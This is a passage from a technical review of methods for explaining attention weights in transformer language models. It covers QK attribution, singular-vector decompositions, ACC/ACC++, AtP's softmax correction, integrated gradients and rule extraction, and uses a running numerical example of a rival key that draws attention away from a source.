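| R: own feature | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| R: G | inactive | +4 | inactive |
| B: bias | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B: own feature | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Scores of T, R, B | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 5, 2 | 1, 3, 0 |

T loses most of its weight when G becomes active, but its score is 3 in both runs, the sum of the same products, +1 and +2. Decomposing T's score therefore doesn't explain why T lost attention. The cause appears only in the decomposition of R's score, where the pair F and G contributes +4.

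Unlike the attention pattern, however, the products can distinguish a stronger key at R from a changed query. With a stronger key, one new product appears at R and the other products stay the same. With a changed query, every nonzero product contains the new query feature F′, so the change must have come from the destination.

QK attribution thus provides the information needed to find a rival, but the analyst has to look at the right position. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because sources compete, and that it may be important to know why a head didn't attend elsewhere. Their method gives the products at every position, including negative ones, but they still had to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

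Doing this by hand is a lot of work. In a 1,000-token prompt, with 10,404 products per score, one head has about 10 million products at the final position alone. Ranking them by size may not help much, since the largest may be common to all sources. If the bias product in the example were +20 instead of +1, it would rank first at T, R and B, and the scores with G active would be 22, 24 and 21, but the weights would be the same as before.

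A rival is even easier to miss when an analyst starts from the edges of an attribution graph. In the example, R has no edge to the answer and therefore no head loading, while T's small edge leads to T's score, which has not changed. The analyst would find R by starting from the source with the most attention instead.

Someone looking for rivals by reading the prompt may also overlook the word at R. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest product paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

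In May 2026, Luger and colleagues described competition among keys as an open problem. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. They didn't know how often heads do this. They had studied only one pair of tokens at a time, and wrote that any logic based on such competition "would be invisible to us".

### Other ways to split a score

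Features are one of several ways to divide an attention score into parts. The alternatives differ mainly in what an analyst needs before starting.

| Method | Parts of the score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Pairs of features | Autoencoders for the residual stream at each layer |
| Singular vectors | Slices of the head's QK matrix | The model's weights and one run on the prompt |
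| Contrastive covariances | Subspaces for chosen features, plus a remainder | A feature chosen in advance, and many keys with and without it |
| Lorsa | Pairs of features, in units that replace the attention layer | A trained replacement for each attention layer, and features to label the pairs |

The method with the fewest requirements is the one that Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tested on GPT-2 Small. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple slices. Applied to a head's QK matrix, it gives

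$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k r_k^\top, \qquad S_{ds} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d^\top p_k)(r_k^\top x_s).$$

Each slice compares one direction at the destination with one direction at the source. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 slices, but 20 or fewer were usually enough to approximate a score, and often two or three were. The number depended on the head's function. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one slice, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, probably because it has to compare everything about the two tokens.

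The slices have no labels, so the analyst must work out what each direction represents. The rule for choosing slices also discards negative contributions. Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of slices whose contributions add up to zero or less. If five slices contribute +5, +2, +1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1 and count as noise. The remaining +5 is close to the true score of 4, but the discarded −3 may have been an important effect. Franco and Crovella traced only cases where one source received more than half of a head's attention, and they left out attention to the first token. In the example with R and T, they would examine R's score but not T's. If an attention sink had taken T's weight, they would examine neither.

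Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a feature they already suspect. For each query, they collect a key that matches it on that feature and another that doesn't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,].$$

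Whatever the two groups have in common cancels in $\Delta C$. Its singular vectors then show which query and key directions represent the feature, and how many there are.

They applied this to prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A model can find the box by the order in which the objects appeared or by the word "jam" itself. In Llama 3.1-8B, a head's query–key space usually had two or three dimensions for order and nine or ten for the identity of the word. When they swapped these components between the keys of two boxes, most of the attention moved from one box to the other. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

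Once they have the directions, they split the query into an order part, a word part and a remainder, and multiply each by all the keys. This splits the score of every source at once, which makes competing sources easier to see. In one prompt, the order part raised the score of one wrong box and the word part raised the score of another. These errors could have gone unnoticed in the attention weights. In the running example, if the chosen direction were the first entry of the query, the split would show 3 for T, 5 for R and 2 for B. It would reveal the high score at R but would not separate G's +4 from the bias, because it splits only the query.

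This approach can't discover a feature that nobody thought to test. Its results can also depend on the order in which the analyst removes overlapping parts from the query. In small trained models, it recovered the correct number of dimensions only when the head had room for all the features. Otherwise, the features shared directions.

An analyst who reads a single head may see only part of a function, because several heads can perform it together. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each attention layer with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which consists of thousands of small units. Each unit writes in a single direction, and only a few are active at any position. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" when a word that came before "you" earlier in the text appears again. On the query side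 it responds to the current word, such as "thank", and on the key side to a "you" that follows the same word. Two of the original heads contribute about equally to this unit.

Training these replacements takes a lot of compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, each replacement layer has about 32,000 units in place of 32 heads, and eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. He et al. drew the training data for each model from 800 million tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include Lorsa units and list the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention.

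Lorsa units learn their own queries and keys, and He and colleagues report that these aren't just copies of the original model's. So a rival that takes attention from a source in a Lorsa unit may not do so in the original model. It is also unclear how often real heads share functions. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of their units drew on several heads, and Jermyn and colleagues found that restricting each multi-token transcoder feature to one head made the results worse. Luger and colleagues suspect that heads share functions, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

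Attempts to find a small, fixed set of simple matches for all of a head's scores have gone less well. Jermyn et al. trained one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and allowed each query feature to interact with only one key feature. They struggled to reproduce the original attention patterns with a reasonable number of active features. Only about a thousand features contributed much, and these were for induction. He et al. also found that their units performed much worse with shorter queries and keys than the original heads had.

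These results are compatible with Franco and Crovella's finding that a few slices can approximate a score, because a head can use different slices on different inputs. But the results suggest that a short list of matches on one prompt may not completely describe a head. Luger and colleagues think some functions may need almost all of a head's dimensions, and they name the head that selects answers as a possible example.

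## Attributing the attention weight when sources compete

In the running example, T's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.114 while its score stays at 3, so explaining the weight requires attributing it to parts of other sources' keys as well as T's. Several methods do this, and they differ in how closely they follow softmax.

### Subtracting one score from another

The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so the simplest method is to decompose that difference:

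$$\ln\frac{A_R}{A_T} = S_R - S_T = x_d^\top W_{QK}\,(x_R - x_T).$$

Any term that adds the same amount to both sources' scores cancels, such as the key-side bias, which adds 1 to each score in the example. With G active, the remaining terms are +4 from G and −2 from T's own feature, so R's score is 2 higher than T's. The softmax turns these terms into factors on the ratio of R's weight to T's. G multiplies the ratio by $e^4 = 54.6$ and T's own feature divides it by $e^2 = 7.39$, so R gets 7.39 times T's weight.

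Each query-side feature contributes its match with R's key minus its match with T's. With the original keys, F adds 1 to R's score and 3 to T's, a contribution of −2. F′ adds 3 to R's score and 1 to T's, a contribution of +2. If both were active, their contributions would cancel and the two sources would receive equal weight.

The decomposition is exact, but it compares only two sources. If B's score rose from 2 to 6, T's weight would fall to 0.047 while the difference between R and T stayed the same. Recovering the weight itself takes the differences from all the other sources:

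$$A_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq T} e^{S_j - S_T}}.$$

When G is active, R adds 7.39 to this denominator and B adds 0.37, so comparing T with R covers most of the competition. The comparison would cover very little of it if the attention had gone to many weak matches instead.

### Relative attention

Comparing a source with all the others at once avoids having to choose a rival. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, did this as part of a method called attention-causal communication (ACC), which looks for the earlier components that caused a head to attend to a token. Contributions to a softmax weight don't simply add up, so they replaced the weight with relative attention, which is the source's score minus the average score of the other sources. With $d$ sources,

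$$c_s = S_s - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \neq s} S_j.$$

This is Lee's centred score multiplied by $d/(d-1)$. In the example it gives these values:

| Source | Relative attention before | Weight before | Relative attention with G active | Weight with G active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.5 | 0.665 | −0.5 | 0.114 |
| R | −1.5 | 0.090 | 2.5 | 0.844 |
| B | 0 | 0.245 | −2 | 0.042 |

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so an analyst can split it into contributions. G, a feature at R, adds nothing to T's score but raises the average of the other two by 2. Under this measure, G does get credit for T's loss, because it accounts for the whole change of −2 at T.

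ACC splits the relative attention of a chosen source over the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix and keeps the smallest set of slices that adds up to the total. It then splits the same total over the earlier components that wrote along those directions, and again keeps the smallest sufficient set. This requires only one run of the model and no patching or trained feature dictionary.

The causal claim depends on a guarantee that Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same method, state as a property of relative attention. If a source receives more than an equal share of the attention, $1/d$, its relative attention is positive. The proof is short:

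1. Suppose $A_s > 1/d$. Multiplying by $d$ and by the softmax denominator gives $d\,e^{S_s} > \sum_j e^{S_j}$.
2. Subtract $e^{S_s}$ from both sides and divide by $d-1$. Now $e^{S_s}$ is greater than the average of $e^{S_j}$ over the other sources.
3. The exponential function curves upwards, so an average of exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average. Therefore $e^{S_s}$ is also greater than the exponential of the other sources' average score.
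4. Taking logarithms, $S_s$ is greater than that average, which means $c_s > 0$.

A source with zero or negative relative attention therefore has a weight of at most $1/d$. An analyst who removes contributions until relative attention reaches zero can be sure the head no longer gives the source more than an equal share. For example, removing G lowers R's relative attention from 2.5 to −1.5 and its weight to 0.090, well below a third.

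The guarantee doesn't hold in the other direction. If G is active and B's score is −2 instead of 2, T's relative attention is $3 - (5-2)/2 = 1.5$, the same as in the original run, but T's weight is 0.119 instead of 0.665. B's very low score offsets R's high one in the average, but it can't do that in softmax.

This gets worse in long prompts. Add 998 tokens to the example, each with a score of −10, which together take almost no attention. When G becomes active, T's weight still falls from 0.664 to 0.114, but T's relative attention only falls from 12.977 to 12.973, because R is now one of a thousand sources in the average. The exact counterpart of relative attention is the log-odds of the weight,

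$$\ln\frac{A_s}{1 - A_s} = S_s - \ln\sum_{j \neq s} e^{S_j}.$$

The last term depends mostly on the highest scores among the other sources. For T in the three-source example, this term rises from 2.31 to 5.05, close to R's score of 5.

So relative attention is better for explaining why a head attends to R than why it stopped attending to T. Even in the long prompt, R's relative attention rises by the full 4 points, and a decomposition would attribute the rise to G. An analyst who started with T's relative attention would see almost no change to explain.

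Franco and Crovella also used the method to study attention sinks. They found signals responsible for the sinks, which they call control signals. On one task, these were on the source side in GPT-2 and on the destination side in Gemma-2 2B. When a sink takes attention from a useful token, an analyst may therefore need to examine the key in one model and the query in another.

### Recomputing the softmax

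An analyst can calculate how a new query or key changes the attention weights instead of replacing softmax with a linear approximation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, added this step to attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron positions to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference in each component's value between two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that value.

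For R's key in the example, the gradient can come from either run. In the run without G, T loses 0.060 of weight per point of R's score, and multiplying by the rise of 4 points gives an estimated change of −0.24. In the run with G, the rate is 0.096 and the estimate is −0.39. The true change is −0.55. In logits, the estimates are 0.48 and 0.77, and the true value is 1.10.

The error can be much larger. If a rival starts with 0.001 of the attention and its pre-softmax score rises by 9, the gradient predicts that T loses 0.9% of its weight, but T actually loses 89%. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. A gradient taken where the curve is flat doesn't reflect the steep part, so a key with a large effect gets a small estimate, which is a false negative.

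Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly, and uses gradients only for what happens afterwards. If $L$ is the output under study and $A'_s$ the weights after the change, then

$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_s (A'_s - A_s)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_s}.$$

The gradient with respect to an attention weight equals the amount its source would contribute if it received all of the head's attention, which is 2 logits for T and zero for R and B. The estimate is therefore $-0.551 \times 2 = -1.10$, which is correct. If R would instead contribute −0.5 logits, the correction gives an effect of 1.48 for restoring R's old key in the run with G, the same as copying the whole attention row. In a real model the estimate is still approximate, because later layers may not respond linearly.

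The whole correction takes less computation than two forward passes. A new query changes only one row of the attention pattern, but a new key can change a row at every later destination. The computation needed for all keys therefore grows with the cube of the prompt length if done naively, but Kramár and colleagues found a method for which it grows with the square.

A test on one prompt pair for Pythia-12B compared the ranking of components by estimated effect with their ranking by true effect. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and patching many of these would have changed an attention weight considerably. The softmax correction produced most of the improvement on this pair.

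A second kind of false negative can remain after the correction. T's loss of attention might directly lower the right answer's score while a later layer offsets the drop. If the two effects almost cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute sizes of the results. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which is needed to detect suppression because it distinguishes a rival from a source that helps.

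The correction credits R's whole key, but an analyst can also subtract only G's 4-point contribution from R's score and recompute the softmax. This is as exact as attribution to a single cause can be.

### Integrating the slope

Removing causes one at a time can understate their combined effect. Suppose the example has a second rival with the same scores as R, so that two features become active and both rivals score 5. T's weight falls from 0.610 to 0.062. Removing either feature raises it only to 0.112, because the other rival still takes most of the attention. These two separate increases add up to 0.10, but removing both features together raises the weight by 0.55, so an analyst who tested them separately could conclude that neither mattered much.

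Integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, divides the whole loss between the causes. It moves all the scores gradually from their starting values to their final values and adds up each one's effect along the way. If $\Delta_i$ is the total change in score $i$, its share of the change in T's weight is

$$\Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_T}{\partial S_i}\, dt,$$

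where $t$ measures the distance along the path. The shares always add up to the total change. By symmetry, the two rivals each get −0.274.

The original example shows why one gradient isn't enough. As R's score rises, the slope of T's weight first gets steeper and then flattens out:

| R's score | T's weight | Change in T's weight per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | −0.060 |
| 2 | 0.576 | −0.122 |
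| 3 | 0.422 | −0.178 |
| 4 | 0.245 | −0.163 |
| 5 | 0.114 | −0.096 |

Multiplying the slope at either end by 4 underestimates the change, because the slope is steeper in the middle. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each interval, multiplying by the interval's width and adding the four results gives −0.541, and smaller steps bring the sum closer to the true −0.551. When only one score changes, integration gives the same result as recomputing the softmax. It becomes useful when several features or sources change the weight together.

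### ACC++ step by step

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, combined ACC's search with integrated gradients. Their method, ACC++, explains the attention weight itself instead of relative attention. It works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a source to which it gives a high weight. The analysis begins with the components that directly affect the logit of interest.
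2. Write the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of earlier components. One search does this at the destination and another at the sources.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, 144 components and 64 directions give 9,216 candidates.
4. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score of every source. Added together, the candidates give the exact row of scores.
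5. Use integrated gradients to attribute the chosen weight to the candidates.
6. Remove the candidate with the highest attribution and recompute the weight. Keep removing candidates in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. Those removed are the explanation.
7. Repeat the analysis for the heads that wrote the removed signals, and continue back through the model.

Write $C_{ij}$ for what candidate $i$ adds to the score of source $j$. Its attribution for the weight of source $s$ is

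$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 A_s(t)\left(C_{is} - \sum_j A_j(t)\,C_{ij}\right)dt,$$

where $A(t)$ is the softmax of the scores multiplied by $t$. At $t=0$ all scores are zero and every source has an equal weight, and at $t=1$ the weights are the real ones. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps.

The bracket takes what the candidate adds to the score at $s$ and subtracts the attention-weighted average of what it adds across all sources. Relative attention also subtracts an average, but weights every other source equally. With attention weighting, a competing source counts for more as it gains attention. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score gets an attribution of zero.

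We can apply the formula to the example with G active by using the key-side parts from the earlier decomposition as candidates.

| Key-side part | Added to scores of T, R, B | Attribution to R's weight | Attribution to T's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T's own feature | 2, 0, 0 | −0.26 | +0.34 |
| R's own feature | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0, 4, 0 | +0.85 | −0.52 |
| B's own feature | 0, 0, 1 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
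| Total | 3, 5, 2 | +0.51 | −0.22 |

Each total is the difference between a source's real weight and an equal share of one third. To explain R's weight, ACC++ would remove G first. R's weight would drop from 0.844 to 0.090, and the search would stop with G as the only key-side signal. In the query-side search, all the scores depend on F, so removing F would leave every source with a weight of one third.

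Franco and colleagues set the threshold at $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of sources and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. They chose that range because the weights in their models and tasks showed a bend there, between near-uniform and unusually concentrated attention. For three sources, the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.83. For a thousand, it is at most 0.0025, so a source could lose nearly all its attention before the search stopped. They call the rule a heuristic and say its effect in other settings is unclear.

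ACC++ also handles models with query and key biases or rotary position embeddings. It folds the biases and rotations into the token vectors beforehand, so the same QK matrix and its singular value decomposition can be used for every pair of positions.

The resulting circuits are much smaller than ACC's. For Gemma-2 2B on indirect object identification (IOI), where a model must name the person who receives something, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 connections to 87 nodes and 215 connections. In GPT-2 Small, the number of nodes fell from 205 to 85. ACC++ can stop as soon as the weight is low enough, whereas relative attention can stay positive after the weight has fallen, as it did for T when B scored −2. But ACC++ also uses more narrowly defined candidates, and these comparisons don't separate the effects of the two changes.

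The smaller circuits agreed with circuits from earlier studies about as well as ACC's did. Removing the signals lowers the chosen attention weight by construction, so Franco and colleagues also tested whether removing them changes the model's answers. On IOI, intervening on the signals changed performance much more than intervening on random ones, while the residual stream's cosine similarity with its original state stayed close to 0.99. This is better evidence that the signals matter, but it comes from one task with short prompts.

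The signals' labels, which a language model wrote, are less reliable. In a test, the label fitted a signal's strongest contexts better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The circuits also stop at MLPs, so if an MLP wrote the signal that attracted attention to R, ACC++ finds the MLP but not what caused it to write the signal.

### What holds a weight down

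Franco and colleagues use ACC++ only to explain high weights, but their formula can also explain low ones, as the last column of the table shows. T's weight is 0.22 below an equal share. T's own feature raises it by 0.34, while G lowers it by 0.52 and B's own feature lowers it by another 0.04. G is the main cause by this calculation, even though it is at another source and adds nothing to T's score.

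The search can also run in reverse, removing the candidates with the most negative attributions until the weight rises, rather than those with the highest attributions until it falls. In the example, removing G alone returns T's weight to 0.665. With two equal rivals, removing the first feature would raise the weight only to 0.112, but the search would then remove the second as well. This extension of ACC++ would need several changes, and Franco and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

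The analyst has to choose when to stop the search. A threshold of 0.83 would be impossible to reach in the example, because T's weight rises only to 0.787 after the search has removed both G and B's own feature. T's weight in a control prompt would be a more sensible target. The analyst also needs a reason to investigate T's low weight. Almost every weight in a long prompt is low, usually because the source is irrelevant, so a low weight is worth investigating only if the head attends to that source in a similar prompt, or if the source contains information the model should have used.

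The candidates would also have to be separated by position. On the key side, ACC++ treats everything a component writes in one direction as a single candidate, regardless of source. Suppose one head wrote both T's own feature and G along the same direction. Their attributions to T's weight would merge into $0.34 - 0.52 = -0.18$, and removing the candidate would eliminate both T's match and R's. Splitting the candidate into a part at T and a part at R would recover the original −0.52.

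Finally, the attribution depends on the starting point. G's attribution is −0.52 when starting from equal weights and −0.551 when starting from the run without G. In the second case, all the other parts get zero because they haven't changed. An analyst who has a control prompt and wants to know why T lost attention should start from the control run. Equal weights can be used when there is no suitable control, but the attribution then explains why T has less than an equal share, which is a slightly different question.

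### Crediting queries and keys while the weights stay fixed

Giving credit to queries and keys isn't enough to account for competition. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes UNPACK, a method that traces an answer back through queries, keys and values in a single pass, without gradients or patching. It keeps the attention weights fixed. At each head, it first divides the credit among the sources according to what each one wrote. It then splits each source's credit into thirds, one for the components that formed its value, one for those that formed its key, and one for those that formed the query. Within the key and query branches, each component's share depends on how much it added to the source's score.

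In the example with G active, the head adds 0.23 to the right answer, all of it from T. UNPACK would send about 0.076 through T's key, two thirds of it to T's own feature and one third to the bias. R wrote nothing, so neither its key nor G gets any credit. If R wrote something negative, its key would receive negative credit for that, but none for the attention it took from T.

The equal thirds are a convention and don't measure whether a head's effect depended more on where it attended or on what it copied, so UNPACK can't replace a comparison of free and frozen patterns. The rankings within a branch are more informative. Earlier patching experiments on IOI had identified heads that act through a later head's queries, and these heads typically ranked first in the query branch and tenth in the key branch.

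UNPACK also calculates an interaction score that does detect G. It is the standard deviation, across sources, of what an earlier component adds to a later head's attention scores. The bias adds 1 to every source's attention score, so its interaction score is zero. G adds 4 at R and nothing elsewhere, so its interaction score is twice that of T's own feature, which adds 2 at T. The interaction score identifies components that can change the attention pattern, but not which source gains or loses weight, or how much.

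Chen and colleagues tested the interaction scores by subtracting a component's output from what later attention layers read and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. Across five Pythia models, the rank correlation between the scores and this damage within a layer averaged between 0.72 and 0.86. But a high contribution may not be specific to the task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit both on IOI prompts and on similar prompts in which no name repeated, while the heads that earlier work had identified received much less credit when no name repeated. Chen and colleagues therefore say their method measures contribution, not causal effect.

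A method can also do well on a common test of attribution without crediting sources for the attention they take from others. Chen and colleagues set the embeddings of input tokens to zero, starting with either the most or the least important according to each method, and measured how far apart the resulting probabilities were. On 300 sentences, a method that passes credit through softmax scored 0.066 and a variant that doesn't scored 0.049. UNPACK, which treats attention weights as fixed and so gives no credit for competition, scored 0.085.

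One choice in UNPACK's design shows why it is hard to give them that credit. When Chen and colleagues divided credit according to attention weight alone, the start marker received the most credit on 32% of IOI prompts, although it writes almost nothing. When they divided it according to what each source wrote, the start marker never came first. But this rule also removes credit from any rival that, like R, takes attention and writes nothing. Going back to attention weights wouldn't solve the problem, because R would then receive most of the credit for an answer it suppresses.

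## Finding the rivals of a feature across many prompts

QK attribution can identify G as the cause in the running example only because G is active in the analyst's prompt. On a prompt without G, there is no contribution from G to decompose. To find what could take attention from T on other prompts, an analyst has to search either a large collection of texts or the model's weights.

### Why active examples hide a rival

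Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature at the destination depends on T, and G keeps it inactive by taking attention from T, then G is missing from every text they read. Most other words are missing from those texts too, so researchers have no reason to notice that G is.

Suppose one in ten texts containing T also contains G. An analyst who reads 20 active examples would expect to find G in two of them, but finds it in none. However, an equally common word that doesn't suppress the feature would also be missing from all 20 texts 12% of the time, and there are thousands of such words. Random inactive texts hardly help, because most of them are inactive simply because they lack T. If one text in a thousand contains T, only one in ten thousand contains both.

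### Rules instead of examples

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe features with rules instead. They study features in the output of a single attention head, and express each one in terms of the features the head reads. If $a_j(s)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at source $s$, the activation of an output feature $g$ is

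$$\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_s A_{ds} \sum_j a_j(s)\, w_j\right), \qquad w_j = r_g^\top W_V\, u_j.$$

The value score $w_j$ is what one unit of feature $j$ would add to $g$ if its token received all the attention. The scores behind the attention weights $A_{ds}$ are sums over pairs of features, as in QK attribution. We can call $m_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$ the match between query feature $i$ and key feature $j$. Each pair corresponds to a pattern in the text, with $j$ at an earlier token and $i$ at the current one. Friedman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule:

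- In a skip-gram rule, the match and the value score are both high, so the pattern activates the output feature. Their illustration is a Canadian city followed later by "speaks", which promotes "English".
- In an absence rule, the match is high but the value score is low, so the pattern suppresses the output feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would suppress "English".
- In a counting rule, the output depends on how often something occurs, or on whether one pattern occurs more often than another. One feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

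Counting also follows from the softmax. If each copy of "games" has the same score as an attention sink and there are no other sources, one, two and three copies receive 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of the attention in total.

### How a distracting key stops a feature

One feature in the first head of GPT-2 Small's first layer is active at the end of web addresses. It responds to "com" when "://" came earlier, as in an address on cnbc.com, but not in the address of twitter.com. Friedman and colleagues call the "twitter" feature a distractor and give these figures:

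| Key feature | Match with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The matches are for features with an activation of 1, so we multiply them by the activations on both sides to get the scores. If all three features have an activation of 10 and we ignore the other tokens, the scores are 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter". The difference of 1.8 gives "twitter" $e^{1.8} = 6.05$ times as much attention, so the weights are 0.142 and 0.858.

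With all the attention, "://" would give the output feature $10 \times 0.119 = 1.19$. With "twitter" present, the output feature receives

$$0.142 \times 1.19 - 0.858 \times 0.07 = 0.11.$$

The attention that "://" lost accounts for 1.02 of the total loss of 1.08, and what "twitter" wrote accounts for only 0.06. A frozen-pattern attribution of this text would report only the 0.06.

The result depends heavily on the assumed activations of 10. The next table repeats the calculation for other activations and adds a comparison with a neutral token, which has a score of zero and writes nothing.

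| Activation of each feature | "://" alone | With a neutral token | With "twitter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 1.190 | 1.190 | 0.109 |

At an activation of 1, the scores are so close to zero that the head divides its attention almost evenly, and "twitter" reduces the input only slightly more than any other token does. At 10, the neutral token has almost no effect, while "twitter" removes 91% of the input. Above about 12.5, the negative contribution from "twitter" outweighs the remaining contribution from "://", and the output feature becomes inactive.

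In this formula, a rival that wrote exactly zero could weaken the output feature but never switch it off, because any positive input keeps the feature active. But a sparse autoencoder's encoder also has a bias, which can set a threshold above zero. The loss of attention alone can then make the feature inactive.

### Extracting the rules

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small, using 2 billion tokens of web text. For the features the heads read, they used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features each. That makes about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features for a single head, so they narrowed the search for each output feature:

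1. Calculate the value score of every input feature and keep the 100 highest as key features.
2. For each of these, keep the 100 query features with the strongest match. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the match by the value score or by using a gradient. The gradient version puts a multiplier on each pair's match and measures, on a small set of texts, how fast the output feature's activation changes with it.
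4. Keep the top pairs as rules, and predict that the output feature will be active if any of the patterns occurs.

The rules were tested on 100 randomly chosen output features per head. For each feature, half the test texts were the ones that activated it most, and half were random texts in which it was inactive. The measures were recall (the share of active cases that the rules predicted), precision (the share of predicted cases that were active) and F1, which combines the two.

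Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though they plot the accuracy without stating exact values. The gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was somewhat lower. Accuracy was generally lower in later layers, which also needed more rules. Some features need far fewer than 100 rules. For one first-layer feature, a single pattern, "If" followed by "then", explains most of the behaviour.

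This test is unlikely to detect a missing absence rule. Skip-gram rules would wrongly predict activity in a text that contained both "://" and "twitter", but a random sample of inactive texts will rarely include one. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision for this reason. Rules can therefore be accurate on this test even if many rivals have gone unnoticed.

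The extraction procedure can't find rivals either, because its first step keeps only the features with the highest value scores. Friedman and colleagues searched for them separately. For each output feature, they took the strongest pair of a key feature $k$ and a query feature $q$, then looked for another key feature that matched $q$ more strongly than $k$ did and had a negative value score.

The paper gives different figures for how often this search succeeded. The abstract reports absence rules for more than a quarter of features in the first layer, the introduction reports a distractor for more than a third of skip-gram features, and the results section reports one for the majority of skip-gram features. The share rises in later layers, so the majority figure may cover the whole model.

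In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples with a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active on average in those examples. But those texts may differ in other ways, so Friedman and colleagues also edited texts. For features in the first layer, they found the word that most activated the distractor and put one to four copies of it at the start of texts that contained the pattern. The output feature's average activation fell further with each copy.

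The softmax should make the activation fall as distractors are added. In the web-address example with activations of 5, one "twitter" reduces the input to 0.21 and four reduce it to 0.05. However, adding any token takes some attention from the others and moves the rest of the text to later positions. A comparison with neutral words in place of the distractors would make the experiment more convincing, but the paper doesn't report one.

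### Keys compete, but queries do not

Softmax works on one destination at a time. As Liu and Deng point out, keys compete for a query's attention, but queries don't compete for a key. Many destinations can therefore give a lot of attention to the same key at once.

In the running example, suppose one later token has the query feature F and another has F′. Ignoring the attention that the two tokens could give to themselves or each other, their weights are:

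| | T | R | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token with F | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1 |
| Token with F′ | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.779 | 0.934 | 0.287 | |

If G becomes active at R, the weights in the F row change to 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. The F′ row stays the same, because F′ doesn't match G. R now receives 1.69 in total, and the whole increase is attention that the other sources in the F row lost. So G is a rival of T for queries with F, but has no effect on T for queries with F′. A search for rivals must therefore fix the query and compare keys.

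The distractor search does this in its last step, but it chooses the query feature that matches $k$ best, even though many other keys may match that query better. Any one of more than 24,000 other features then qualifies as a distractor if it matches the query more strongly than $k$ does and has a negative value score. This test is fairly easy to pass, so the share of features with a distractor is best read as the share with a possible rival.

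The search can also miss real rivals, because it checks only one pair for each output feature and requires a negative value score. R in the running example writes nothing, so the search would miss it, even though it lowers the right answer's logit by 1.10. Searching for any source that would contribute less than the head's current total would also find rivals with zero or small positive value scores.

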